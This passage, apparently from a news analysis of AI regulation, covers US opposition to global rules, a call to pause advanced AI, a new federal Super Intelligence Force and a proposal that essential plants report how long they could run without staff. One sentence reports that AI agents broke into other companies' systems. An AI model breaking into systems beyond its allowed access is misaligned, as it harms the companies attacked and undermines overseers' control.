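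Stricter rules look unlikely in the United States for now. VOA reports that Trump has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Representative Yassamin Ansari, by contrast, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A new federal Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

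The complaint that law arrives too late is fair for AI models, whose makers began promising outside audits only after their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. It is premature for self-sufficient production, which nobody has achieved yet. Governments could begin by requiring operators of power stations, chip factories and other essential plants to report how long the plants could run without staff or outside supplies. This requirement would hardly slow operators down, so a country could adopt it alone.
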